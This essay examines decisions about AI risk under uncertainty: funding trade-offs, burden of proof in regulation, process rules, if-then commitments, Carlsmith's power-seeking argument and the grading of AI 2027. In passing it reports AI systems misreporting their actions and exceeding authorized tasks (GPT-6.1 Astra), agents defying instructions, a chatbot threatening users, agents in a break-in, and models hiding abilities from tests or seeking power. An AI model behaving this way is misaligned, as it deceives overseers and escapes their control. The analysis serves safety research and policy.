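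Some critics think warnings about existential risk have already backfired by making AI sound immensely powerful, which attracts investment and encourages nations to race. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry. That seems right about most of the money, but the warnings may still have had some effect, and nobody can compare our world with one where people kept quiet.

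Efforts to reduce a risk can backfire, which is a reason to choose carefully among them. Warning a government that its rival may soon have a decisive weapon could easily start an arms race. Testing whether AI agents obey an order to stop seems much less likely to do so. Efforts to solve well-defined problems can backfire too. Youth crime is familiar and easy to count, yet Scared Straight, a program meant to deter it, did harm. Researchers found that harm because they had a comparison group, which people trying to prevent extinction will never have.

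### Paying to find out

If nobody knows which row of the table is true, some of the money could be spent on finding out. Suppose a donor thinks the first row has a 1 in 200 chance of being true and the last row has a 199 in 200 chance. Each unit of money spent on the vague hazard is then expected to save about 408 lives, compared with 500 for the well-understood one, so the donor prefers the well-understood one. Spending ten units on it saves 5,000 lives.

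Suppose the donor spends one unit on research that reveals which row is true. In 199 cases out of 200, the other nine units go to the well-understood hazard and save 4,500 lives. In the remaining case, they save 720,000. The average is about 8,100, so spending a tenth of the budget on research raises the expected number of lives saved by about 60 per cent. The research is worth paying for even if it has only a one in seven chance of succeeding.

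Research isn't always the best use of money, though. A donor who thinks the two rows are equally likely should spend all ten units on the vague hazard immediately, because research would cost more than it gained. Research is valuable because it might change a decision, so it helps most when the best choice is in doubt.

The eight-week collaboration gives a reason to expect less from research on AI risk, since answers to even the best questions that participants found would hardly have narrowed their disagreement. But those questions were about how likely a catastrophe is. Research on tractability, such as testing whether a particular method of supervising AI agents works, could be useful even if people never agreed on that probability. Garfinkel also thought that examining the case for prioritizing AI might be especially valuable, since the conclusion could affect how people spend money for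 years.

### Working only on what is measurable

A problem can be easy to specify precisely and still hardly worth solving. After a BBC journalist advised people to unplug their phone chargers to save energy, the physicist David MacKay tested six chargers and power supplies, which together used one watt, according to 80,000 Hours. If nobody in Britain ever left a phone charger plugged in again, the country would save at most 0.01 per cent of its energy.

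Even when a problem is well specified, attempts to solve it may not work. David Anderson of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American group, estimated that perhaps three quarters or more of rigorously tested social programmes have small effects or none. A fair comparison therefore measures a speculative project against a typical programme in a familiar field, not only against the few that have been shown to work.

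80,000 Hours argues that a donor who required rigorous evidence in advance would have to give up research and political advocacy, which have historically been among the most powerful ways to do good. Coefficient Giving adds that if an idea has strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal, somebody has probably funded it already. It compares philanthropy to the kind of investing in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

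This is a good argument against demanding proof, but on its own it would justify almost any eccentric project, since bad ideas lack funding too. Investors in new companies find out within several years which companies succeeded. But someone who pays for work to prevent extinction may never learn whether it made a difference, so they can't easily get better at choosing what to fund.

### Two urns

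Many people dislike unknown probabilities in themselves, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each hold 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they win on red or on black. This is odd, because preferring it for red suggests that they think the second urn has fewer than 50 red balls, and preferring it for black suggests that they think it has fewer than 50 black ones, which can't both be true if it holds 100 balls.

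Some economists consider the preference a mistake. Ellsberg thought it could be reasonable, and GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends a similar attitude, that people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. This does not imply that they should leave vague hazards alone, because the hazards would remain and doing nothing about them is also a bet with unknown odds.

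A cautious donor might judge each option by the worst result that nobody can rule out. In the invented example, the most dangerous possibility is that the vague hazard has a 1 per cent chance of happening and the money removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk. The money then saves 800 lives, against 500 for the well-understood hazard, so the donor chooses the vague one. But if the money might instead increase the risk by 0.001 per cent, the worst result is 800 more deaths, and the donor chooses the well-understood one. Ambiguity aversion makes people take an unknown hazard more seriously but trust an untested remedy less, and which effect is stronger depends on the remedy.

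### Dividing the money

A donor can split money between the two hazards. The first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities, and 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If so, spending x on a problem does A ln x of good, where A reflects its scale and tractability, and another dollar does A/x. The donor does the most good when the last dollar is equally useful on each problem, which means dividing the money in proportion to A. If two problems had the same A and the donor halved it for one because that problem was hard to specify, that problem's share would fall from a half to a third.

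The rule fails when work is useful only once it is finished. *Against neglectedness* makes this criticism of the whole framework, since adding one more person to a neglected project may achieve little until others complete it. Whether AI risk is like that depends partly on whether methods of control must work the first time, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. If they must, a half-finished method may be almost useless, and so may a small grant towards it. If people will have time to correct failures, as their critics at Mechanize believe, even modest improvements will prevent some accidents.

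## What may governments justify before the risk is well understood?

A donor who backs the wrong project wastes their own money, but a government that misjudges AI harms other people. Restricting a harmless technology takes freedom and income from people who may never have shared the government's fears, while leaving a dangerous one alone exposes people to a risk they didn't choose. In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable.

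Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. Some impose duties on a developer once the computation used to train a model passes a set threshold. But developers have since made models more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer, so a model can improve a good deal without passing that threshold.

Waiting doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Developers know what went wrong during training and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Models can also increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

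Still, the evidence has grown. In a February interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year. He went further in September in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, saying that companies' AI agents had recently acted in dangerous ways against instructions. People who wanted to wait can reply that waiting worked, since the evidence came from incidents that companies contained, but whether it works again depends on whether the next incidents are also small.

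### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the use of p(doom) in policy partly because the estimates are unreliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the people whose freedom they limit. For example, a government that wants to restrict the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would have to convince the people and companies who benefit from such models to give them up because of a speculative danger. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on those who call for restrictions.

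The principle applies only to the use of public power, so a company may still rely on forecasts for its own decisions. It also allows a lower standard of justification for lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption.

One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the reader asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Inaction is also a choice, and it affects people who had no say in it, because they can't opt out of the consequences when a company releases a powerful model. The belief that the model is safe enough is also controversial, and some reasonable people reject it.

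This reply shows that the principle needs a default for cases where neither side can prove its claim, but not that governments should restrict AI. The law uses both possible defaults. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while a software company can usually sell a new program until someone shows that it does harm.

For the most advanced AI, the choice of who must prove their case practically decides the outcome. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, so a developer who had to meet the standard for medicines could release very little. If critics had to prove the danger instead, they would rarely succeed, because developers hold the information they need. A fairer arrangement would require stronger proof for more burdensome restrictions,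 which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say, and would also require developers to share the evidence that both sides need.

### Policies that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* suggests protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of incidents, and help for defenders, including programmers who use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. These would be useful even if AI never threatened humanity, because companies can already conceal faults and criminals already attack software.

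Such policies may not be enough if the risk is high. Suppose that a catastrophe would reduce welfare by 10,000 units, and a government is considering three policies (all figures are invented). Incident reporting does 1 unit of harm, brings 2 units of everyday benefits, and removes 1 per cent of the risk. Compulsory testing, with a power to block releases, does 20 units of harm, brings 5 units of everyday benefits, and removes 20 per cent of the risk. A ban on training larger models does 500 units of harm, brings no everyday benefits, and removes 60 per cent of the risk.

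| Policy | Net benefit if there is no risk | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Compulsory testing | −15 | 5 | 385 |
| Ban on larger models | −500 | −440 | 700 |

Incident reporting has a net benefit in every column, and it is the only policy that passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. But if the risk is 20 per cent, a government that adopts only incident reporting gains 21 units when it could have gained 700. Their test rules out the other two policies however likely a catastrophe is, because it requires a policy to have a net benefit in the first column.

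On these figures, testing is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.75 per cent, and the ban is better than doing nothing if the risk is above about 8.3 per cent. The AI experts' estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament fell on both sides of each threshold. A government can adopt incident reporting without choosing a probability, but it has to choose one to decide whether to go further.

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the last row, because they expect restrictions to make a catastrophe more likely. If they are right, the ban does harm in every column. But their prediction needs evidence just as much as the claim that the ban would help.

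### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have stopped companies from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. He said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. The same year Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. In 2025 a slightly larger group, which also included Narayanan, argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that policy should follow the evidence and also speed up its production.

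Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to the 2024 version in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is valuable but think the existing evidence is skewed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study some harms less because those harms are hard to measure. And a good record can mislead people about a danger that has not yet caused harm. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful missions made engineers less attentive to safety warnings before the tenth, when it exploded.

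Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what AI developers can do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these help people gather evidence. They list 15 process rules and similar measures, such as registering advanced models with the government, paying outsiders to assess risks, and reporting incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

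Governments may have to make such rules compulsory, because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help an opponent in court. A company that voluntarily documents its risks could therefore end up worse off than a competitor that doesn't.

Casper and colleagues' main historical precedent is tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison has weaknesses. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so opponents of regulation were resisting existing evidence. Casper and colleagues also chose precedents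 in which the danger turned out to be real, including acid rain and the ozone layer.

The case of the sweetener saccharin shows that an early alarm can be false. In 1977, after studies found bladder cancer in rats fed large amounts of saccharin, the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban. Congress suspended the ban, required a warning label and asked for more research. Scientists eventually found that the rats developed cancer through a mechanism that doesn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The ban would have been a mistake, while the label did little damage during the years it took to find this out, which supports the distinction between the two kinds of rule.

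Process rules place some burden on companies. Casper and colleagues call the drawback of registration practically negligible, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible, but less so for independent risk assessments, which take time and skilled staff. Casper and colleagues point out that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, but smaller companies may find it harder.

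Critics of evidence-based policy also have reason to be suspicious about motives. According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 article didn't disclose that five of the 17 people who wrote it had ties to for-profit companies. Readers should know this, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong. The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest, because both now want governments to help produce evidence. They still disagree about how much evidence is enough to justify a rule that seriously restricts developers.

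In 2025, the year after Newsom's veto, California adopted a process rule, SB 53. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This gives officials more information but largely leaves open what they should do if it is alarming.

### Deciding in advance

An if-then commitment settles this question in advance by specifying the response to a particular observation. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if tests show that a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues describe such commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a framework.

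People can support the same commitment to act if a trigger occurs without agreeing on how likely the trigger is. Suppose the response would cost $1 billion. A sceptic who gives the trigger a 1 per cent chance of ever occurring expects the commitment to cost $10 million. Someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance expects it to cost $500 million, but also thinks the protection is much more likely to be needed. If the government imposed the same measures today, it would spend the full $1 billion on something the sceptic considers almost certainly unnecessary.

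If-then commitments also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's principle better than a rule based on p(doom), because an official can point to a test result when explaining a restriction. People can argue about the trigger and the response before anyone knows which company will face the restriction.

But they still have to agree on which observation matters, whether the tests would detect it, and whether the response would be strong enough. Setting and measuring the threshold is also difficult. They also have to believe there will be time to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect no second chance against a system able to kill everyone, have little reason to trust a plan that begins when somebody observes such a system. A trigger would be much more useful in the long period of smaller failures that Barnett and his co-authors expect.

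The companies' frameworks differ in what they require. Meta, for instance, says it will not release a model in its "high" risk category and will stop developing one in its "critical" category. Most frameworks don't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, although such limits are normal in aviation and nuclear power. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. This is encouraging because the companies treated an unclear result as a reason for caution. However, outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow their frameworks, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept them unevenly. Without a law, a company can also change its commitment when keeping it becomes expensive.

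### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026), the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but OpenAI did not think this made up for the faults.

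OpenAI tested the model, disliked the results and held it back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. The decision resembles an if-then commitment, and OpenAI didn't need a probability of catastrophe or proof that the model had harmed a customer to make it.

However, no public commitment seems to have required OpenAI to hold the model back. Press reports don't mention one. Bengio and colleagues' summary of the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework lists biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but not exceeding instructions or misreporting actions. An internal rule or a later version of the framework may have required the decision, but the public evidence suggests that OpenAI used its own judgement.

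This makes the case a less reassuring precedent for other releases. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but nobody has said publicly which ones. So outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a more profitable model. Jain said safety decisions involve a trade-off. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, so a release that went wrong might have harmed the company more than usual.

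OpenAI may withhold its own product for any reason, but a government that blocked the release would owe the company and its customers an explanation. Test results like these would be a better explanation than p(doom), because reasonable people would find it hard to dismiss repeated evidence that a model misreports its own actions. The government would still have to show that this behaviour could cause enough harm to justify blocking the release.

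## How can an argument about AI risk be broken into claims that can be checked?

An argument that a model's misbehaviour could lead to serious harm, or that AI could cause extinction, has several steps, and anyone who objects to a decision based on it will want to know which step to dispute. The usual procedure is to replace disputed words with what each speaker means, write out the premises, give each one a probability, find the claim the speakers disagree about most, and turn that claim into a question with a date and a test. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applied much of this procedure to the fear that people will lose control of AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith's critics have identified most of the method's weaknesses.

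### Replacing the word

The first step is for each speaker to restate their claim without the word that is causing trouble. Yudkowsky calls this tabooing a word, after the party game in which players describe something without naming it.

In November 2026 the blogger Zvi complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who compare their AI "timelines" are often timing different things. That month *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had a headline saying that the "intelligence explosion" would happen in 2027 after all, while Zvi warned readers not to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Their disagreement looks smaller when both forecasts are about the same milestone, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Lifland and colleagues thought this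 would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Zvi put the chance below 50 per cent, "but not so far under".

Carlsmith defines or replaces several troublesome words. He uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean only better at things like planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and he invites readers who dislike the word "intelligent" to substitute that list. Instead of "AGI", he describes systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. A system could have all three properties and still write novels badly, so readers can assess his argument without deciding what counts as general intelligence.

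He also explains what he means by "incentives", because people might object that nobody wants to build an AI system that seeks power. In his sense, there are incentives to make flammable tables if customers will buy tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, even though customers would prefer fire-resistant ones.

The replacements also contain vague words, such as "reasonably well", and replacing those would introduce others. Carlsmith admits that two people arguing about one of his premises may interpret it differently. It makes sense to stop replacing words when the remaining vagueness no longer affects their disagreement.

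### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about what will happen by 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

| Premise | Probability, if the premises above it are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
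| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

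Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and forgetting this can produce a badly wrong answer. Suppose systems could do $1 trillion of damage in this way only if the first three premises were true. The chance of such damage, judged from today, would then be 14 per cent. Someone who entered 14 per cent in the fourth row instead of 65 would be counting their doubts about the first three premises twice, and the product of the first four rows would fall from 14 per cent to about 3.

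Carlsmith gives a reason for each figure, and the reasons are often more useful than the figures. His main doubt about the second premise is that collections of specialized programs might handle most tasks, so that nobody needs systems that plan. He doubts the fourth partly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and make people more careful. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of humans losing control.

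In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which premise he had changed his mind about, and much of the benefit of separating them is lost.

The product is also very sensitive to the probability given to each premise. Someone who gives all six premises 80 per cent gets a total of 26 per cent, while someone who gives them all 60 per cent gets about 5 per cent. These two people would sound much alike in conversation, since both think every premise is more likely true than false. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He admits that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood, so the premises are a better guide to his thinking than the total is.

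### Does a long chain make the risk look small?

Nate Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5 per cent, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he called that figure "much too low". He thinks it is more natural to see many routes to disaster than one route with many conditions. Yudkowsky calls the error he suspects in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy.

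In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him even odds at each stage, and so about a 2 per cent chance overall, but Trump won the nomination. One surprise does not discredit a forecast of 2 per cent. But a candidate who has survived four stages is usually stronger than people thought at the start, so his odds at the fifth should be better than even. When an argument has several premises, it is hard to imagine properly that the earlier ones have come true, and people who fail to do so give the later ones too low a probability.

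Another possible bias is a reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. If the right probability for each of five premises is 99 per cent, their product is 95 per cent. A cautious person who gives each one 90 per cent gets 59 per cent, and could get an even lower figure by splitting the argument into more premises.

The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that don't follow the listed steps. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive.

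Carlsmith discusses all three problems. He accepts that his total is a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit his premises. To see whether the number of premises mattered, he restated the argument with only three, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He acknowledges that this is a weak test, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six. His better reply is that a single overall guess can also be biased. Some events do depend on many conditions, and a short argument can hide them.

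Sceptics make the opposite objection, that Carlsmith's six premises contain unstated conditions that could fail. The fifth is probably an example, because nearly all of humanity would lose power permanently only if the systems survived attempts to shut them down and kept the machines they depend on running, and people never recovered. Someone who gave each of these conditions a 70 per cent chance would have to give the premise 34 per cent, and would probably think of further conditions.

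In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether AI systems with a wide variety of goals would be motivated to seek power, an idea that underlies several of the premises. Researchers have tried to prove this mathematically, and Thorstad raises five challenges to their theorems, one of which comes from a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. If the idea is wrong, Carlsmith's figures for the third, fourth and fifth premises should all fall. However, the idea could be true even if the theorems fail to prove it. Carlsmith also tried to avoid relying on the idealized models of agents that such theorems tend to use, and his figure of 40 per cent for the third premise already reflects considerable doubt.

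Narrower premises leave less room for hidden conditions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a set of related claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test existing models for this knowledge, but they can't test a premise about 2070 that way.

People who worry about bias in either direction can also write a second chain, for the good outcome. Suppose things will go well if developers find a reliable method of control, every leading company uses it, it keeps working as systems improve, and nobody steals a model and removes the controls. Someone who gives each condition 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 41 per cent chance of safety. If they also give Carlsmith's six premises 80 per cent each, they get a 26 per cent chance of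 catastrophe. Both figures are lower bounds, since things could go well or badly in ways that neither chain describes, so their probability of catastrophe must lie between 26 and 59 per cent. Carlsmith's chain alone would make the risk look like 26 per cent, and the second chain alone would make it look like 59.

### Finding the crux

Once two people have given figures for the same premises, they can work out where their disagreement comes from. Suppose a sceptic gives Carlsmith's six premises 50, 60, 10, 30, 10 and 90 per cent (invented figures). The sceptic's total is 0.08 per cent, and Carlsmith's is about 63 times as high. Dividing Carlsmith's figure for each premise by the sceptic's shows how much that premise contributes to the gap. The third and fifth premises contribute a factor of 4 each, the fourth about 2.2, and the other three only about 1.8 between them. The two would therefore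 do better to discuss control, the subject of the third and fifth premises, than when such systems will be possible. Even if they agreed completely on the timing, Carlsmith's total would still be about 49 times the sceptic's.

A disagreement is a crux only if resolving it would change a person's conclusion, so even a large gap between two people's views may not be one. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux, in which two people look for one claim that would change both their minds. Each person asks what they would conclude if they turned out to be wrong about that claim.

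This question rules out many obvious candidates, including scores on AI tests. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, points out that people who expect human-level AI later do not necessarily expect slower progress on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. They may think benchmarks are a poorer measure of how close human-level AI is. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and the founders of Mechanize. Both sides could predict next year's scores correctly, and that would not show which of them is right.

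Carlsmith's reasoning about the third premise suggests a better check. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before a system is released, unless the system actively pretends to be safer than it is. A sceptic who trusts testing would have to worry more if dangerous systems regularly passed the tests, and someone who expects deception should worry a little less if careful investigators kept looking for it and found none. So the two could agree to watch whether systems that pass their developers' tests go on to seek power when people use them.

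### A question with a date and a test

"Do dangerous systems pass the tests?" is still too vague to bet on. The annual State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) sets a good standard by requiring a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Naming a judge also helps. The pair might ask whether, by the end of 2028, METR or a government institute will report that a commercially released model broke into a computer system without authorization after passing its developer's safety tests.

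Predictions are easier to check when they define their terms. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. The post rates it "mostly false" but warns that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin also predicted AGI by the end of 2025, but he defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a particular kind of software as competently as he could. That definition is eccentric, but it let readers establish that his prediction was simply false.

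Even well-written questions leave some room for judgement. In 2026, the State of AI Report graded ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, three misses and five "partials". Its editors grade their own predictions and tell readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

Making a claim precise enough to check can also turn it into a different claim from the one people cared about. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The two write that if they believed this, they would support making the safe transition to AGI a global priority. But the question counted a machine as equal to humans if it did well enough in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the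 96 per cent on that definition, and thought it meant little for policy, since exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

They would prefer forecasts of how AI changes people's work or how much armies spend on it, though they concede that these are harder to define and measure. The milestone that Lifland and colleagues use has the opposite fault from the Metaculus question, because it is important but hard to check. The milestone is reached when a company would rather do without its human researchers than without AI, but a company is unlikely to face exactly that choice, let alone announce its answer.

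Carlsmith thinks his own premises are too imprecise for a prediction market and encourages others to sharpen them, but he warns that a very precise version can exclude scenarios that belong in the argument. The question about break-ins has this weakness too. A model might seek power by manipulating its users without breaking into anything, or METR might lack the access it needs to find out. It is therefore safer to ask several imperfect questions about the same premise than to rely on one.

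### Grading a whole scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes several years of the future in enough detail for readers to check it against what happens. Kokotajlo and colleagues found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, so they gave figures for revenue, test scores and computing power, although this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks a specific hypothesis is worth working out even if it is unlikely.

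In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, also published the assessment.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
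| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

A pace of 65 per cent means that progress over the year was about two thirds of that predicted in the scenario, not that 65 per cent of the predictions came true. The company's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. It took six months to reach a level that in the scenario took two, so the pace on that measure was roughly a third.

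When the forecasters published their scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They already expected events to move more slowly than in the scenario, so falling behind it counts less against them. They can still use the grading to stretch the rest of the timetable. At 65 per cent of the original pace, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence, which filled 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

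### What self-grading leaves open

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose how to grade their own scenario, and some of their choices affect the result considerably. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 gives a rate of progress that is 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, and the median is 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories instead, so that computing power would not dominate, and got a lower figure. They do not seem to have tried to flatter the scenario, since they also published the alternatives and a spreadsheet and pointed out an error in one of their own graphs. Progress on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was at 66 per cent of the pace shown in the faulty graph, but 104 per cent of the pace their model actually implied.

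In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead graded it again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and gave a figure of 70 to 90 per cent, with Kokotajlo choosing about 75. This time they left out old predictions about test scores and computing power. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up software research when the scenario began, which made the measured pace look worse. Their biggest miss was on how prominent AI would be in public opinion. They wondered whether they had picked a bad survey for this, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. Each decision is defensible, but they made all of them after seeing what had happened.

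Expressing the result as a pace also favours the scenario, because it assumes that events are following the predicted path and measures only how fast. In the mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI projects and prioritises acquiring computing power. The forecasters say this does not seem to have happened, and adjusting the speed would not make the prediction correct. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* raises the more serious problem that nobody can grade claims about whether AI systems share their developers' aims the way they grade a test score. Whether the story ends in catastrophe depends on those claims.

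By November, whether the world was behind or ahead of *AI 2027* could depend on the measure used. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The technology writer Ramez Naam, an outside critic, argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of research tasks AI can complete in real work, and that the gap is growing. Both could be right, because Naam relied on data from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic had not released comparable figures.

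More grading by outsiders would help, but outsiders need something to measure. The February grading used METR's task-length estimates, among other measures. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure. A forecaster writing the next scenario could at least name an independent judge and fix the scoring formula before the results come in.

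## How can a vague danger be turned into something that can be measured?

Most attempts to measure AI risks start by listing them. One of the largest lists is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery and colleagues compiled it by searching academic databases for earlier classifications of AI risk, following up their references, and asking the people who wrote the classifications what else to include. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version had about 770 entries in August 2024. The repository had 1,612 entries from 65 classifications in spring 2025 and 1,725 from 74 in March 2026. It grew because the team read more documents, so its growth is not evidence that AI became more dangerous.

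### What a shared list can settle

The repository sorts each entry by cause and by subject. The cause covers whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. There are seven subject domains, such as misinformation and malicious actors, divided into 24 subdomains.

Two people who say "AI cyberattack" can use these categories to check whether they mean the same thing. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, a person causes the harm intentionally and after the chatbot's release. In the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents caused the harm before release. The break-in also counts as intentional, because the repository uses that word for any expected result of pursuing a goal.

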